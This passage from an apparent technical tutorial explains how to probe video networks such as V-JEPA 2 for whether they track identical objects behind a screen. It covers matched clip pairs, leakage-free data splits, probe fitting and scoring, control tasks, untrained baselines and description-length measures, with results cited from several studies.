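Newer models do better. According to *Ask About the Right Moment*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 94 percent of the cup clips and 96 percent of the card clips correctly, and GPT-6.1 answered all of them correctly. GPT-6.1 also scored 92.5 percent on the 107 real clips. Because all of these clips were public before GPT-6.1 was trained, the paper checked whether the model had memorised the answers. GPT-6.1 answered all 56 newly generated card clips correctly, and mirroring the real clips left to right barely changed its accuracy, which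 was 91.3 percent compared with 92.2 percent on the originals.

Both GPT models write out reasoning before they answer, which may matter a great deal. Liu and Lee prove that tracking five or more identical objects through videos of any length is too hard for a fixed-depth transformer that answers directly, assuming a widely held conjecture in complexity theory. Two objects are easier in principle, because the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even. In practice, even small cases can be hard to learn. A small model that Liu and Lee trained to answer directly on 500 three-cup clips was still at chance after 60 passes through the data. But another model, Molmo2, went from near chance to 91 percent after a short round of training to write out the target's path first. A few objects and a few crossings are therefore a sensible start for a probing study, since a failure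 on a long shuffle may reflect the limits of a single pass through the network.

### A hidden mark

In the cup and card games, the viewer sees a mark that identifies the target, and then the mark is hidden. *Ask About the Right Moment* calls the time when the mark is visible the "evidence moment". The lamp from the earlier example can serve as the mark if it flashes before the balls reach the screen and is dark when they come out.

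Besides giving the network a reason to track the balls, the mark closes a loophole in the original labels. If the label is "came in from the left", then the ball on the right after the screen is A exactly when there are two lanes. A network could remember only that there are two lanes, as a fact about the table, and a linear probe on the right-hand ball would score 100 percent. With a lamp in a randomly chosen ball, there are four kinds of clip, which should be equally common:

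| Ball with the lamp enters from | Behind the screen | Ball with the lamp leaves on |
|---|---|---|
| Left | The balls pass | Right |
| Left | The balls collide | Left |
| Right | The balls pass | Left |
| Right | The balls collide | Right |

If the label is now "has the lamp", neither the lanes nor the place where the lamp came in helps to predict it without the other. A linear probe can't get the answer by adding up separate records of the two facts, for the same reason it failed on the four pairs of activations earlier. So if a linear probe can read the label from one activation, the network must have done at least part of the work of combining them.

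The next flash must not appear in the frames the network receives, because a network that processes the whole clip together could use it to identify the balls. A longer version of the clip can include the flash for testing the network's predictions. When the mark is an object inside a container, the clips also need controls for whether the network treats the container as occupied by default. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) includes a box that never held a ball and a ball that leaves the frame as the box closes.

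### Pairs that match on both sides of the screen

Random assignment makes the label independent of the frame only on average. If a coin flip decides whether the balls pass or collide in each of 200 test clips, a probe that reads only the side will typically score 3 or 4 points above or below 50 percent. Matched pairs remove this variation. The generator makes each clip twice, once with a pass and once with a collision, and keeps the approach and the exit identical pixel for pixel. The two clips differ only in what happens behind the screen and in the earlier footage that reveals the lanes. Without that footage, the pair would be useless because the network would receive the same input twice. A probe that uses only the current frame must give both clips the same answer, so it gets exactly one of them right.

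Riochet and colleagues took matching further by building clips in sets of four. Each clip begins with one object or two, a screen rises and hides everything, and the screen then comes down to show one object or two. Combining both beginnings with both endings gives two possible clips and two impossible ones. The possible pair and the impossible pair contain exactly the same frames and differ only in how those frames fit together over time. A similar set for the balls would combine a flash on either ball before the screen with a flash on either side afterwards. For a given number of lanes, two of the four combinations are possible.

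Pairs also allow a stricter score that counts a pair as correct only if both answers are right. Independent guesses would get 25 percent of pairs right, and a probe that always gave both clips the same answer would get none. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, used this score to probe video networks on pairs of similar videos, one physically plausible and one not. Their most powerful probe, which could combine activations from different times, got 95 percent of pairs right with the first version of V-JEPA. When they replaced each video with a single repeated frame, it got only about 11 percent right. That is well below the score for independent guesses, as expected if the probe usually could not distinguish the two frames of a pair.

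They also shuffled the frames of each video. On a second benchmark, *IntPhys 2* (2025), shuffling made no difference to two of the three probes they trained on V-JEPA 2.1, so those probes can't have depended on the order of events. A similar check is useful for identity clips, since a probe that still identifies the balls after shuffling may be using a cue the designer missed. If the score falls, the result is harder to interpret, because a network may handle scrambled or frozen video badly for unrelated reasons.

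Matched pairs are also useful for testing a model's own predictions. *The Flip Test* (2026) gave 11 video models pairs of starting frames that should lead to opposite outcomes, such as a seesaw tipping one way or the other. Among the pairs that could be judged clearly, the models predicted the same outcome for both frames in 72 percent of real pairs and 89 percent of simulated ones. A model that does this can get half of the individual clips right without responding to the difference that determines the outcome.

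### Splitting the clips into training and test sets

A probe can also score well by memorising its training examples if the test set contains near copies of them. Neighbouring frames of a clip look almost the same and usually have the same label, so all frames of a clip must go into the same set. Woo (2026), in *The frame-level leakage trap*, measured the effect of ignoring this rule in three networks trained to separate surface colours from lighting in frames of an animated film. All three scored 1.6 to 2.0 decibels higher on the test set when frames from the same scene could appear in both sets than when whole scenes were held out. Their squared error was about a third lower. With longer training, the advantage grew to more than 10 decibels, which is more than a tenfold difference in squared error.

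Such overlap is common. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) audits the UCR archive, a widely used collection of 128 datasets of measurements over time, and finds that in 41 of them the test set is not independent of the training set. It also explains that the right split depends on what is being tested. A classifier meant to recognise a kind of thing should be tested on individuals that were not in the training set, while one meant to recognise known individuals should be tested on new recordings of them. One of the archive's datasets is meant to test whether a classifier can recognise five people, but each person was recorded in only one session, so a classifier could succeed by recognising the session.

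An identity probe should work for any pair of balls, so the test set needs new balls as well as new clips. It also needs new paths and new scenes, with different tables, lighting and camera positions. If the clips reuse twenty paths, and the balls pass on some and collide on others, a probe could recognise each path by the speed at which the balls come out and memorise its outcome. Holding out paths for the test set prevents this, as does making both a passing and a colliding version of every path.

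When the data is split into training and test sets, both clips of a matched pair must go in the same set. Their final frames are identical but have opposite labels, so a probe that memorised one during training would tend to get the other wrong in testing, and its score could fall below chance. Punzo and colleagues kept pairs together, along with all four clips of each *IntPhys 2* scene, and checked that no pair, video or recorded event appeared in more than one set.

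Even a careful split can't remove a shortcut that runs through the whole dataset. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives an example from software that detects attacks on networks of connected devices. With one set of features, the classifier detected 14 percentage points more of the attacks when the data was split at random than when whole recordings were held out. But when it used timestamps, it scored above 99 percent with either split, because the times of the attacks also identified them in new recordings. Similarly, if the balls always came out later after a pass than after a collision, a probe could use that delay equally well on new tables, new balls and new paths.

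## Choosing the activations, training the probe and reporting the score

The researcher runs each clip through the network with its weights frozen and saves the activations. Even a short clip produces many activation vectors. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, probed a version of V-JEPA 2 with 24 layers. It divides a 16-frame clip into eight time steps of two frames each, and each step into 196 patches. That makes 1,568 tokens per layer and 37,632 activation vectors per clip, each with 1,024 numbers. A linear probe takes one vector per example, so the researcher has to choose a layer, a patch and a time step, or a way to combine several vectors.

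### Choosing the patch and the time step

For the two balls, the label is "has the lamp", and the obvious activation to probe is the one for the patch that contains the ball after it comes out from behind the screen. The ball's recorded path shows which patch that is. If the ball covers several patches, the researcher can average their activations without mixing the two balls. Each token covers two frames, so the second token after the ball appears is a safer choice than the first, which may include a frame in which the screen still hid part of the ball.

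Information about a ball can, however, lie outside the ball's own patch. Joseph and colleagues tried to read the direction of a rolling ball from single patches of V-JEPA 2. Probes on single patches became reliable only around layer 8, but a probe on the average of all patches did moderately well before that by combining weak signals from across the frame. In the early layers, a probe trained on one half of the frame failed to generalise to the other half. If a probe on one patch fails, the information may be spread over many patches or take a different form in different places.

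### What averaging over tokens removes

Averaging all the tokens of a clip, known as pooling, collects scattered information into one vector, but it can destroy exactly the information an identity probe needs. Suppose each ball's token is the sum of an object code (a for ball A, b for ball B) and a position code (l for left, r for right). The two possible arrangements then add up to

A left, B right: (a + l) + (b + r) = a + b + l + r

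B left, A right: (b + l) + (a + r) = a + b + l + r.

The sums are equal, and so are the averages if the other tokens don't change, so no probe on the average can distinguish the two arrangements, however powerful it is. A linear probe on the right-hand token can distinguish them, because that token is b + r in the first case and a + r in the second. Weights that point along a − b give the second case a higher score.

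Pooling preserves the arrangement only if the tokens contain something beyond this sum. For example, a network might add a vector m to each ball's token in the arrangement "A left, B right" and subtract m in the other arrangement. The totals over the two balls' tokens would then differ by 4m between arrangements. A pooled probe's success is therefore informative, but its failure may only mean that averaging removed the information about the arrangement.

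The same argument applies to time. If each token were an object code plus a time code, averaging over a clip would erase the order of events. Real networks are more complicated, because each token combines two frames and the layers then pass information between tokens. Punzo and colleagues trained pooled linear probes to judge whether events in *IntPhys 2* were physically possible. Each scene in the benchmark has two possible and two impossible clips, and it counts as correct only if both possible clips score higher than both impossible ones. Random scores would get a scene right one time in six. On the first version of V-JEPA, the pooled probe got 51 percent of scenes right with the frames in order and 22 percent with them shuffled, so the average evidently depended on the order of the frames.

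### Information from later frames

In V-JEPA 2's encoder, each token's activation can depend on every other token in the clip, including later ones. An activation computed for a moment when a ball is behind a screen can therefore depend on the frames where the ball comes out as well as those where it goes in. If a probe can read the ball's position from that activation, the network could have interpolated between those frames rather than followed the hidden ball.

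To rule out information from later frames, the researcher can end the clip while the ball is still hidden, run the network again and probe the same moment. Shortening the clip may affect the activations for unrelated reasons, so it helps to check that a probe can still read something simple, such as the position of the screen. Networks with causal attention don't need this test, because each step draws only on itself and earlier steps.

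Even with the later frames removed, a probe may succeed because the network can still use earlier frames that show the object, which is a weaker ability than memory. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, a box closes over a ball and moves away without opening again. For the 3.5 seconds after the box closed, a linear probe on its tokens could tell whether a ball was inside, scoring between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect. Later frames could not have revealed the ball, but the earlier frames that showed it were still part of the same input. As the paper points out, the result therefore doesn't show that the network maintains a record of the ball from one stretch of input to the next.

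### Fitting the weights

For an activation h, the probe computes a score for each label and applies softmax:

z = Wh + b, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

W has one row of weights per label, and b holds one constant per label. If the scores for "has the lamp" and "no lamp" are 1 and 0, the probabilities are 73 and 27 percent.

Training chooses W and b to minimise

−(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + λ‖W‖²,

where N is the number of training examples and yᵢ is the correct label for example i. The first term, the cross-entropy, is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. In the example above, the clip would add 0.31 to the sum if the ball has the lamp and 1.31 if it doesn't. An even guess would add 0.69 either way.

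The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, a probe that already classifies every training clip correctly could keep reducing the loss by making all its weights larger, so training would never converge. The penalty also makes the probe rely more on large differences between the activations than on tiny ones. Because the penalty's effect depends on the scale of each number in h, researchers usually rescale the activations first, using averages and spreads from the training clips only.

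For a numerical property such as position, the usual choice is ridge regression, which minimises squared error with the same kind of penalty. If H holds the training activations as rows and Q the true positions, both with their averages subtracted, the best weights are

W = QᵀH(HᵀH + λI)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. The usual score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does worse than the average scores below 0. Angles need extra care, because 1° and 359° are almost the same direction but very different numbers. Joseph and colleagues solved this by having their probe predict the sine and cosine of the angle.

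A position probe is worth training even in a study of identity. If it can't locate a visible ball, the researcher may have saved the wrong activations or matched them to the wrong clips, and a failure to decode the lamp from those activations would mean little.

### Why training accuracy means nothing

In 1965 Thomas Cover published a formula for the number of ways to divide points into two labelled groups with a linear boundary. For N points in d dimensions, the number is

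2 Σₖ₌₀ᵈ (N − 1 choose k).

The points have to be in general position, which rules out special alignments such as three points on a line in a plane. For three points in a plane, the formula gives 8, which is every possible labelling. For four points, it gives 14 of the 16. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are those that give one label to one pair of opposite corners and the other label to the other pair, as in the earlier example of four pairs of activations that the linear probe could not classify correctly.

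With 600 clips and 1,024 dimensions, the sum includes every binomial coefficient for N − 1 = 599, so it equals 2⁵⁹⁹ and the formula gives 2⁶⁰⁰, which is again the number of all possible labellings. The probe fits the labels perfectly if it satisfies one equation per clip, w·hᵢ + b = 1 or −1, and it has 1,025 adjustable numbers with which to satisfy 600 equations. A linear probe could therefore reach 100 percent on the training clips even if a coin flip decided each clip's label. Even with 2,050 clips, it could fit half of all possible labellings.

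These sizes are realistic. Punzo and colleagues had 604 training clips from *IntPhys 2*, and one of the networks they probed was the version of V-JEPA 2 with 1,024 numbers per activation. The main exception to the rule is a network that processes each frame separately. Its activations after the screen are identical for the two clips of a matched pair, so no probe could fit their opposite labels.

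Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, had only 216 training clips for activations of 768 numbers each, and warns that a probe trained this way can do worse than chance on new clips. Alam therefore reduced each activation to the 64 directions in which the activations varied most. In 64 dimensions, a linear probe can perfectly fit fewer than two in a billion of the possible labellings of 216 clips, so a perfect fit to the training set would be unlikely to happen by chance.

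Alam's other remedy is riskier. If a probe scored below 50 percent on the validation clips, Alam reversed its answers and reported the reversed accuracy. With 72 validation clips, a network that contained no information would average about 55 percent under this rule. The rule can't by itself explain Alam's best result of 70 percent, but it would make a weak result hard to interpret. Splitting matched pairs between the training and test sets can also push scores below chance, and reversing the answers would hide that mistake.

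### Choosing settings without using the test clips

The training clips determine W and b. The researcher should choose λ and the layer by comparing scores on the validation clips. The test clips then provide a single final score.

Musa, Forghani and colleagues (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, followed this procedure with V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, the successor to VideoMAE. They tried seven penalty strengths at each of 25 points in the smaller network and 41 in the larger ones, for up to 287 combinations. They used validation data to choose the best combination and measured its score on the test set. Punzo and colleagues tried 20 combinations of settings for each linear probe. They also used validation scores to decide when to stop training, and then trained the chosen version with three random seeds to see how much the result varied.

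Searching for the best score on the test clips can make a lucky result look like a discovery. Suppose the lamp probe is right on 120 of 200 independent test clips, or 60 percent. The standard error for guessing is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points, so this score is 2.8 standard errors above chance. Guessing would get 120 or more right only 0.284 percent of the time.

But if 60 percent was the best score from 24 layers, all tested on the same 200 clips, there were 24 opportunities to get a score that high by chance. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the probability by the number of attempts, which gives 24 × 0.284 percent = 6.8 percent, so the result no longer passes a 5 percent test.

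The correction is somewhat too strict, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and their scores tend to rise and fall together. A permutation test accounts for this. The researcher keeps every layer's predictions, shuffles the test labels in the same way for all layers, and records the best layer's accuracy. After thousands of shuffles, the original best score passes if fewer than 5 percent of them produced one at least as high. Choosing the layer on the validation clips and testing only that one is simpler, and a score of 60 percent then needs no correction.

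All of this assumes that the 200 clips are independent. Ten frames from each of 20 clips also make 200 examples, but if the probe's answers rarely change within a clip, those examples provide little more information than 20 independent ones. The standard error is then about 11 points, and a score of 60 percent is less than one standard error above chance.

Matched pairs need a different calculation, because a probe that ignores the difference between the two clips always gets exactly one right. Suppose that among 100 pairs, a probe gets both clips right in 30 pairs, both wrong in 10, and only one right in the other 60. Its accuracy is again 60 percent. The 60 split pairs aren't evidence either way, so the test should compare the 30 with the 10. A guessing probe would be as likely to get both clips right as both wrong, and 30 out of 40 is 3.2 standard errors above an even split.

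### Where video networks make physical information readable

Joseph and colleagues trained a probe at every layer to classify clips from the original IntPhys benchmark as physically possible or impossible. They averaged all of a clip's tokens into one vector. In each of three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy was close to 50 percent in the early layers, then jumped to between 85 and 95 percent about a third of the way through the network. Accuracy peaked in the middle third and declined towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar jump, but the smaller versions did not show it reliably.

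Joseph and colleagues divided the clips into five groups and held out each group in turn. They seem to have used the same held-out groups to choose the settings and to report the scores, which would make the scores slightly too high. This bias is very unlikely to explain a jump of 35 points or more at the same relative depth in three networks.

They also made 392 clips of a single rolling ball, combining eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions. A linear probe could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but could read its direction only from about the depth where plausibility became readable. This jump in performance also appeared when probes distinguished shuffled videos from normal ones, but not when they counted objects or classified photographs, so it was not a general effect of depth.

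Musa and colleagues got a very different result on *IntPhys 2*, which has more varied scenes. Their pooled linear probes stayed near chance at every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, although the same method identified camera movements well. But Punzo and colleagues' pooled linear probes clearly beat chance on the same benchmark.

The two studies score their probes differently, which may be part of the explanation. Musa and colleagues measured how often a possible clip scores higher than an impossible one when the two can come from different scenes. If a probe gives all the clips from one scene higher scores than those from another, that difference can outweigh the effect of plausibility. Punzo and colleagues compared clips only within a scene, where such differences cancel out.

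The type of probe mattered even more. Punzo and colleagues compared pooled linear probes with attentive probes, which are small networks that take in all the tokens and can combine information across time. They tested the largest available version of each of six networks, including LTX-Video, which generates videos by gradually removing noise. They used *IntPhys 2* and the pairs of similar videos described earlier, where independent guesses score 25 percent.

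| Network | *IntPhys 2*, linear | *IntPhys 2*, attentive | Video pairs, linear | Video pairs, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |

(The scores are percentages of scenes or pairs correct, at each network's best layer.)

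On *IntPhys 2*, VideoMAE came last with the linear probe and first with the attentive one, and its score rose by more than 40 points between the two. The test set had only 51 scenes, so each score has a standard error of six or seven points. Chance could easily explain VideoMAE's lead over V-JEPA 2 with the attentive probe, but it is unlikely to explain a rise of more than 40 points.

The video pairs give firmer evidence because the test set had 989 of them. LTX-Video beat VideoMAE by 14 points with the linear probe but lost by 9 with the attentive one. Some of LTX-Video's linear score may come from a wider search, since Punzo and colleagues probed it at four layers and ten noise levels, and the other networks only at four layers. Still, the ranking of these networks differs greatly between the two probes. The attentive probe's scores are higher, but they are harder to credit to the network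 because the probe can itself combine information over time.

The best layer also varied between studies. For V-JEPA 2, the linear probe did best at the final layer on both of Punzo and colleagues' benchmarks, whereas Joseph and colleagues' scores peaked in the middle of the network. A researcher looking for object identity therefore has to search all the layers again rather than reuse the best layer from an earlier study of plausibility.

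Neither Joseph and colleagues nor Punzo and colleagues probed identity. A plausibility probe detects impossible events, but two identical balls can either pass each other or collide, so the probe doesn't need to distinguish the two. The clips of the rolling ball contained only one object. Joseph and colleagues also read the directions of individual objects in CLEVRER, a set of videos of several objects moving and colliding, but those objects differ in colour, shape or material, so a probe could find one by its appearance without any record of where it had been.

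## Checking that the probe has not learned to track the objects itself

Any probe that takes in activations from several moments, such as an attentive probe, can combine information over time. Tracking objects in a moving scene may require nothing more, so such a probe could track the two balls even if the network doesn't.

### Probes that do the tracking

Suppose that a network processes each frame separately, and that some weights w read a ball's position from its activation, so that w·h(t) = x(t). A linear probe on two consecutive activations can give the later one the weights 2w and the earlier one −w. Its output is then

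2x(t) − x(t−1) = x(t) + [x(t) − x(t−1)],

which is the ball's current position plus the distance it moved in the last step. If the ball keeps its velocity, this is its next position. For example, a ball at 30 and then 34 centimetres will next be at 38. With the weights (k + 1)w and −kw, the probe predicts the position k steps ahead. Five steps ahead, the same ball will be at 54 centimetres, which may be behind the screen. A researcher who trained this probe to predict where the hidden ball is could get an almost perfect score from a network with no memory at all.

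*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) includes a linear probe of this form, which takes two consecutive activations from a model of a simulated pushing task and predicts the action taken between them. Its R² was between 0.86 and 0.89 in four versions of the model. But a linear probe on a single activation could predict the state of the scene with an R² of about 0.9, and a weighted sum of two activations can give the difference between their states. The two-activation probe may therefore have computed some of the actions itself.

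Constant-velocity extrapolation can't identify the two balls, because it always predicts that they pass each other, and in half of the clips they collide. More powerful probes don't have this limit. A small multilayer network could work out which ball has the lamp from two activations, one from the frame where the lamp flashes and one from a frame that shows the lanes. A probe with attention could find those two frames by itself. In a shell game with two cups, a recurrent probe would need even less from the network. If each activation records only whether the cups are swapping at that moment, the probe can start with +1 for "target on the left" and flip the sign at every swap.

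The simplest way to keep the probe from tracking the objects itself is to give it one activation from one moment. A pairwise probe needs two activations, and it can do the last step of the tracking itself if we test it only on the ball that comes out on the right. The number of lanes alone then determines which ball that is, so the probe can multiply the starting side, which it reads from the earlier activation, by the number of lanes, which it reads from the later one. Training and testing one probe on the balls that come out on both sides prevents this, because the answer then depends on three facts (the starting side, the number of lanes and the exit side). A product of two activations can combine all three only if the network has already combined two of them.

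### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how easily it does so. They probed ELMo, a language model, for each word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one random tag, so "cat" might be tagged as an adverb wherever it occurs. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

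They did the same for a second task, in which the probe must find the word that a given word depends on grammatically. For the control, they randomly attached each distinct word to itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
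| Dependency | Pairwise | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

(Accuracies are in percent.)

For parts of speech, the hidden layer added only 0.1 points on the real task but more than 21 on the control task. Shrinking it from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was then the most common precaution, but it did not reliably help. The pairwise probe's low selectivity matters here because pairwise probes are the natural choice for identity over time. A probe with low selectivity could have reached its score on the real task by memorising, though low selectivity doesn't prove that it did.

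### A control task for object identity

Barez and colleagues describe a control task as assigning random labels to inputs. In Hewitt and Liang's version, each random label goes to a recurring type of input, such as a word, rather than a single example. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, also used pairs and triples of consecutive words as types when the property they probed depended on two or three words.

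A ball's type can combine its starting place and its appearance. Suppose both balls in a clip have the same colour, and there are five colours and ten starting places on each side of the table. That makes 100 types. Each type gets a fixed random label, 0 or 1. For example, a red ball that starts in the third place on the left might have the label 1 in every clip, whether it passes the other ball or collides with it. The researcher then trains the same kind of probe on the same activations, with these labels in place of "has the lamp".

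If a coin flip decided each label, some colours would have more 1s than 0s, and a probe that read only the colour would average about 59 percent accuracy. Instead, for every colour, five of the ten places on each side should be labelled 1 and the other five 0. Speeds and starting times should also vary independently of the starting place, so that the way a ball comes out doesn't reveal where it started.

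The control is useful only if the test clips contain types that the probe met in training. If a fraction s of the test balls have familiar types, a perfect memoriser gets all of those right and half of the others, so the highest score it can expect is

s + (1 − s)/2.

With s = 0.8, that is 90 percent. When s = 0, it is 50 percent, and every probe is at chance on the control task, however much it can memorise, so selectivity is just accuracy on the real task minus chance.

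*Cosine Misleads* (2026) appears to use a control that doesn't measure how much the probe could memorise. The paper probes vision-language models for the answers to multiple-choice questions. For the control, it gives each question a random letter from A to D and uses cross-validation, holding out a fifth of the examples at a time. If no question appeared in both the training and held-out sets, the control probe could only guess the held-out letters. In that case, the reported selectivity of more than 25 points shows that the main probe beat guessing on new questions, which is still worth knowing.

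This conflicts with the earlier advice to test an identity probe on new balls and new paths. The solution is to use two test sets, one with new clips of familiar types to measure selectivity, and one with only new types to test whether the probe generalises.

### Shuffled labels

Another common control shuffles the real labels between clips, so that all the frames in one clip get the labels of another. Here too, memorising doesn't help a probe on held-out clips, because a clip's labels no longer depend on its contents. But the control can show how much a probe gains from time alone. Suppose the label is "ball A is now on the left", which is true at the start of every clip and at the end of half of them. Shuffling labels between whole clips preserves that pattern, so a probe that reads only the time step still beats chance.

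Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used both kinds of control on language models that write out their reasoning. They copied activations from the reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and trained a linear probe to predict which copies would lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning lead to the right answer more often, so a probe could do well using only each activation's position in the reasoning.

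In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe ranked a successful activation above an unsuccessful one 84 percent of the time, averaged over 25 tasks. One control measured how well the probe can recognise a position in the text and look up its label. It gave each position a fixed random label, and the probe scored 62 percent. The probe could do this on new questions because every question has a first position, a second position and so on, just as the same starting places recur in new clips of the balls. The other control measured how much the probe benefits from differences in success rate between positions. It shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, and the probe scored 55 percent.

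A shuffled control can also provide a baseline for a probe's error. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, probed models that had learned to control simple simulated machines, such as a pole balanced on a cart. They divided each probe's error by that of a probe trained on shuffled targets. In most conditions, position errors were between 0 and 7 percent of the control's, and velocity errors were between 3 and 22 percent. These percentages measure how much better the probes did than a probe without useful labels, but not how much the probes could have memorised.

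### A control that changed the verdict

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained probes with one hidden layer on six language models to name the colour of an object. The probes scored between 0.82 and 0.88 on objects that were not in the training set. Control probes, trained with the colours randomly reassigned among the objects, scored between 0.88 and 0.99 and beat the real probe in every model. Without this control, Nadaf would have concluded that all six models contained the colour in readable form.

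The control probes scored so well because the test was too easy. An answer counted as correct if the right colour was among the probe's ten best guesses, and the objects had only about eight colours between them. A probe could ignore the object, list the usual colours and still score about 0.88. The control probes can't have scored so well by memorising objects, because the test objects were new.

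The scores don't support Nadaf's further conclusion that none of the decoders could recover colour, because a measure that allows ten guesses among eight colours could hardly have detected the information if it was there. The same method gave a clear positive result for the first letter of a word in an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2, where the real probe scored 0.91 and the control 0.35.

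### Untrained networks

Unlike control tasks, which change the labels, another check keeps the labels and replaces the trained network with one that has the same architecture but random weights. If a probe reads identity equally well from both networks, the identity information did not come from training.

This can happen even with the lamp label, which a linear probe can't compute from separate records of the flash and the lanes. Let p be +1 if the flash was on the left and −1 if it was on the right, and let q be +1 for two lanes and −1 for one. The ball that comes out on the right has the lamp exactly when p = q. Suppose two units compute max(0, p + q) and max(0, −p − q). Their sum is 2 when p = q and 0 otherwise, so a linear probe can read the answer. A large network with random weights may contain units similar enough to these by chance. A good score on the trained network still means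 that the network combined the two facts, but it indicates that the network learned to combine them only if untrained networks score lower.

Untrained networks can be strong baselines. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe tagged parts of speech with 96.3 percent accuracy on an untrained version of ELMo, compared with 97.2 and 96.6 percent on the two layers of the trained one. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), Li, Cotterell and Sachan found a much larger gap for another language model, GPT-2, where their linear probe scored 89.6 percent on the trained network and 38.8 percent on the untrained one.

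These studies differ in many ways, but their results probably contrast partly because they used different kinds of "untrained" network. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained vectors for individual words and randomised only the layers that combine them, while the GPT-2 version had no trained weights at all. A study of the balls could use both baselines. Randomising every layer would show what training contributed overall, and randomising all but the layers that process single frames would show what it contributed to linking frames over time.

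An untrained network can also be too weak a baseline. *The (Butter)fly Dream* (2026) tested a model of the fly's visual system on moving scenes with altered timing. When the alteration was slight, the readout scored 0.73 on trained networks, 0.54 on untrained ones and 0.56 on the brightness of the image (chance is 0.5). With stronger alterations, the score from brightness rose to 0.84, but the untrained networks never scored above 0.63. Random weights had evidently made the information harder to read than it was in the input, so a trained network can beat an untrained one without improving on the input.

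### Training-set size and description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy but need very different numbers of examples. Hewitt and Liang describe earlier work by Zhang and Bowman, in which untrained language networks almost matched trained ones when the probe had plenty of data but fell clearly behind when it had little. Plotting accuracy against the number of training clips is therefore more informative than a single score.

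Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turn that curve into one number. Imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the activations. The first t₁ labels go without any help from a probe, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on those labels, and the sender uses the probe's probabilities to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total length in bits is

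L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to all the correct labels in the next block.

For the balls, suppose there are 800 labels, in blocks that end at 100, 200, 400 and 800. The first 100 labels take 100 bits to encode. If the probe then gives each correct label a probability of 0.8 in the second block, 0.9 in the third and 0.95 in the last, those blocks take about 32, 30 and 30 bits, for a total of 192. If the probe on another network stays at 0.5 until it has been trained on 400 labels and then jumps to 0.95, it needs 100 + 100 + 200 + 30 = 430 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the property is much easier to learn from the first network.

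Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's task, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was only slightly higher for real tags than for random ones, at 97.5 percent compared with 91.9, but the code lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. On the word vectors below that layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, at 96.3 percent compared with 93.7, but their code was still much longer, at 302 kilobits compared with 173. Eight of the ten probe designs tested on these word vectors were more accurate on the random tags, but the random tags had the longer code in all ten.

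With few examples, a probe can have good accuracy but assign poor probabilities. In *Cosine Misleads*, the probe's accuracy was more than 25 points above the control's for all five versions of the model. For three of them, however, its probabilities for the held-out answers were worse than a baseline that ignored the activations and used only how often each letter was correct. A researcher who gets a long code should therefore check whether the probe is overconfident before concluding that the information is missing.

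Neither selectivity nor description length detects the probe that computes 2x(t) − x(t−1). A probe can learn this rule from a few examples, so the description length is small, and the rule doesn't help it fit random labels, so selectivity can be high. These checks detect probes that memorise labels or need many examples to learn the task. Limiting the probe's inputs is still the way to guard against one that tracks objects by a simple rule.

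### How strong should a probe be?

Not everyone agrees that probes should be weak. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that a researcher should always use the most accurate probe available. They take the goal of probing to be measuring the mutual information between the activations R and the property T, which is how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about T. For any probe q,

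I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H_q(T | R) is the average number of bits per label that the probe needs on new data. The lamp label has an uncertainty of 1 bit. If a probe needs 0.4 bits per label, the activations contain at least 0.6 bits about the lamp. A better probe can only bring this estimate closer to the truth, because no probe can predict new labels from information that isn't there. In this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the network represents the property or the probe has learned the task.

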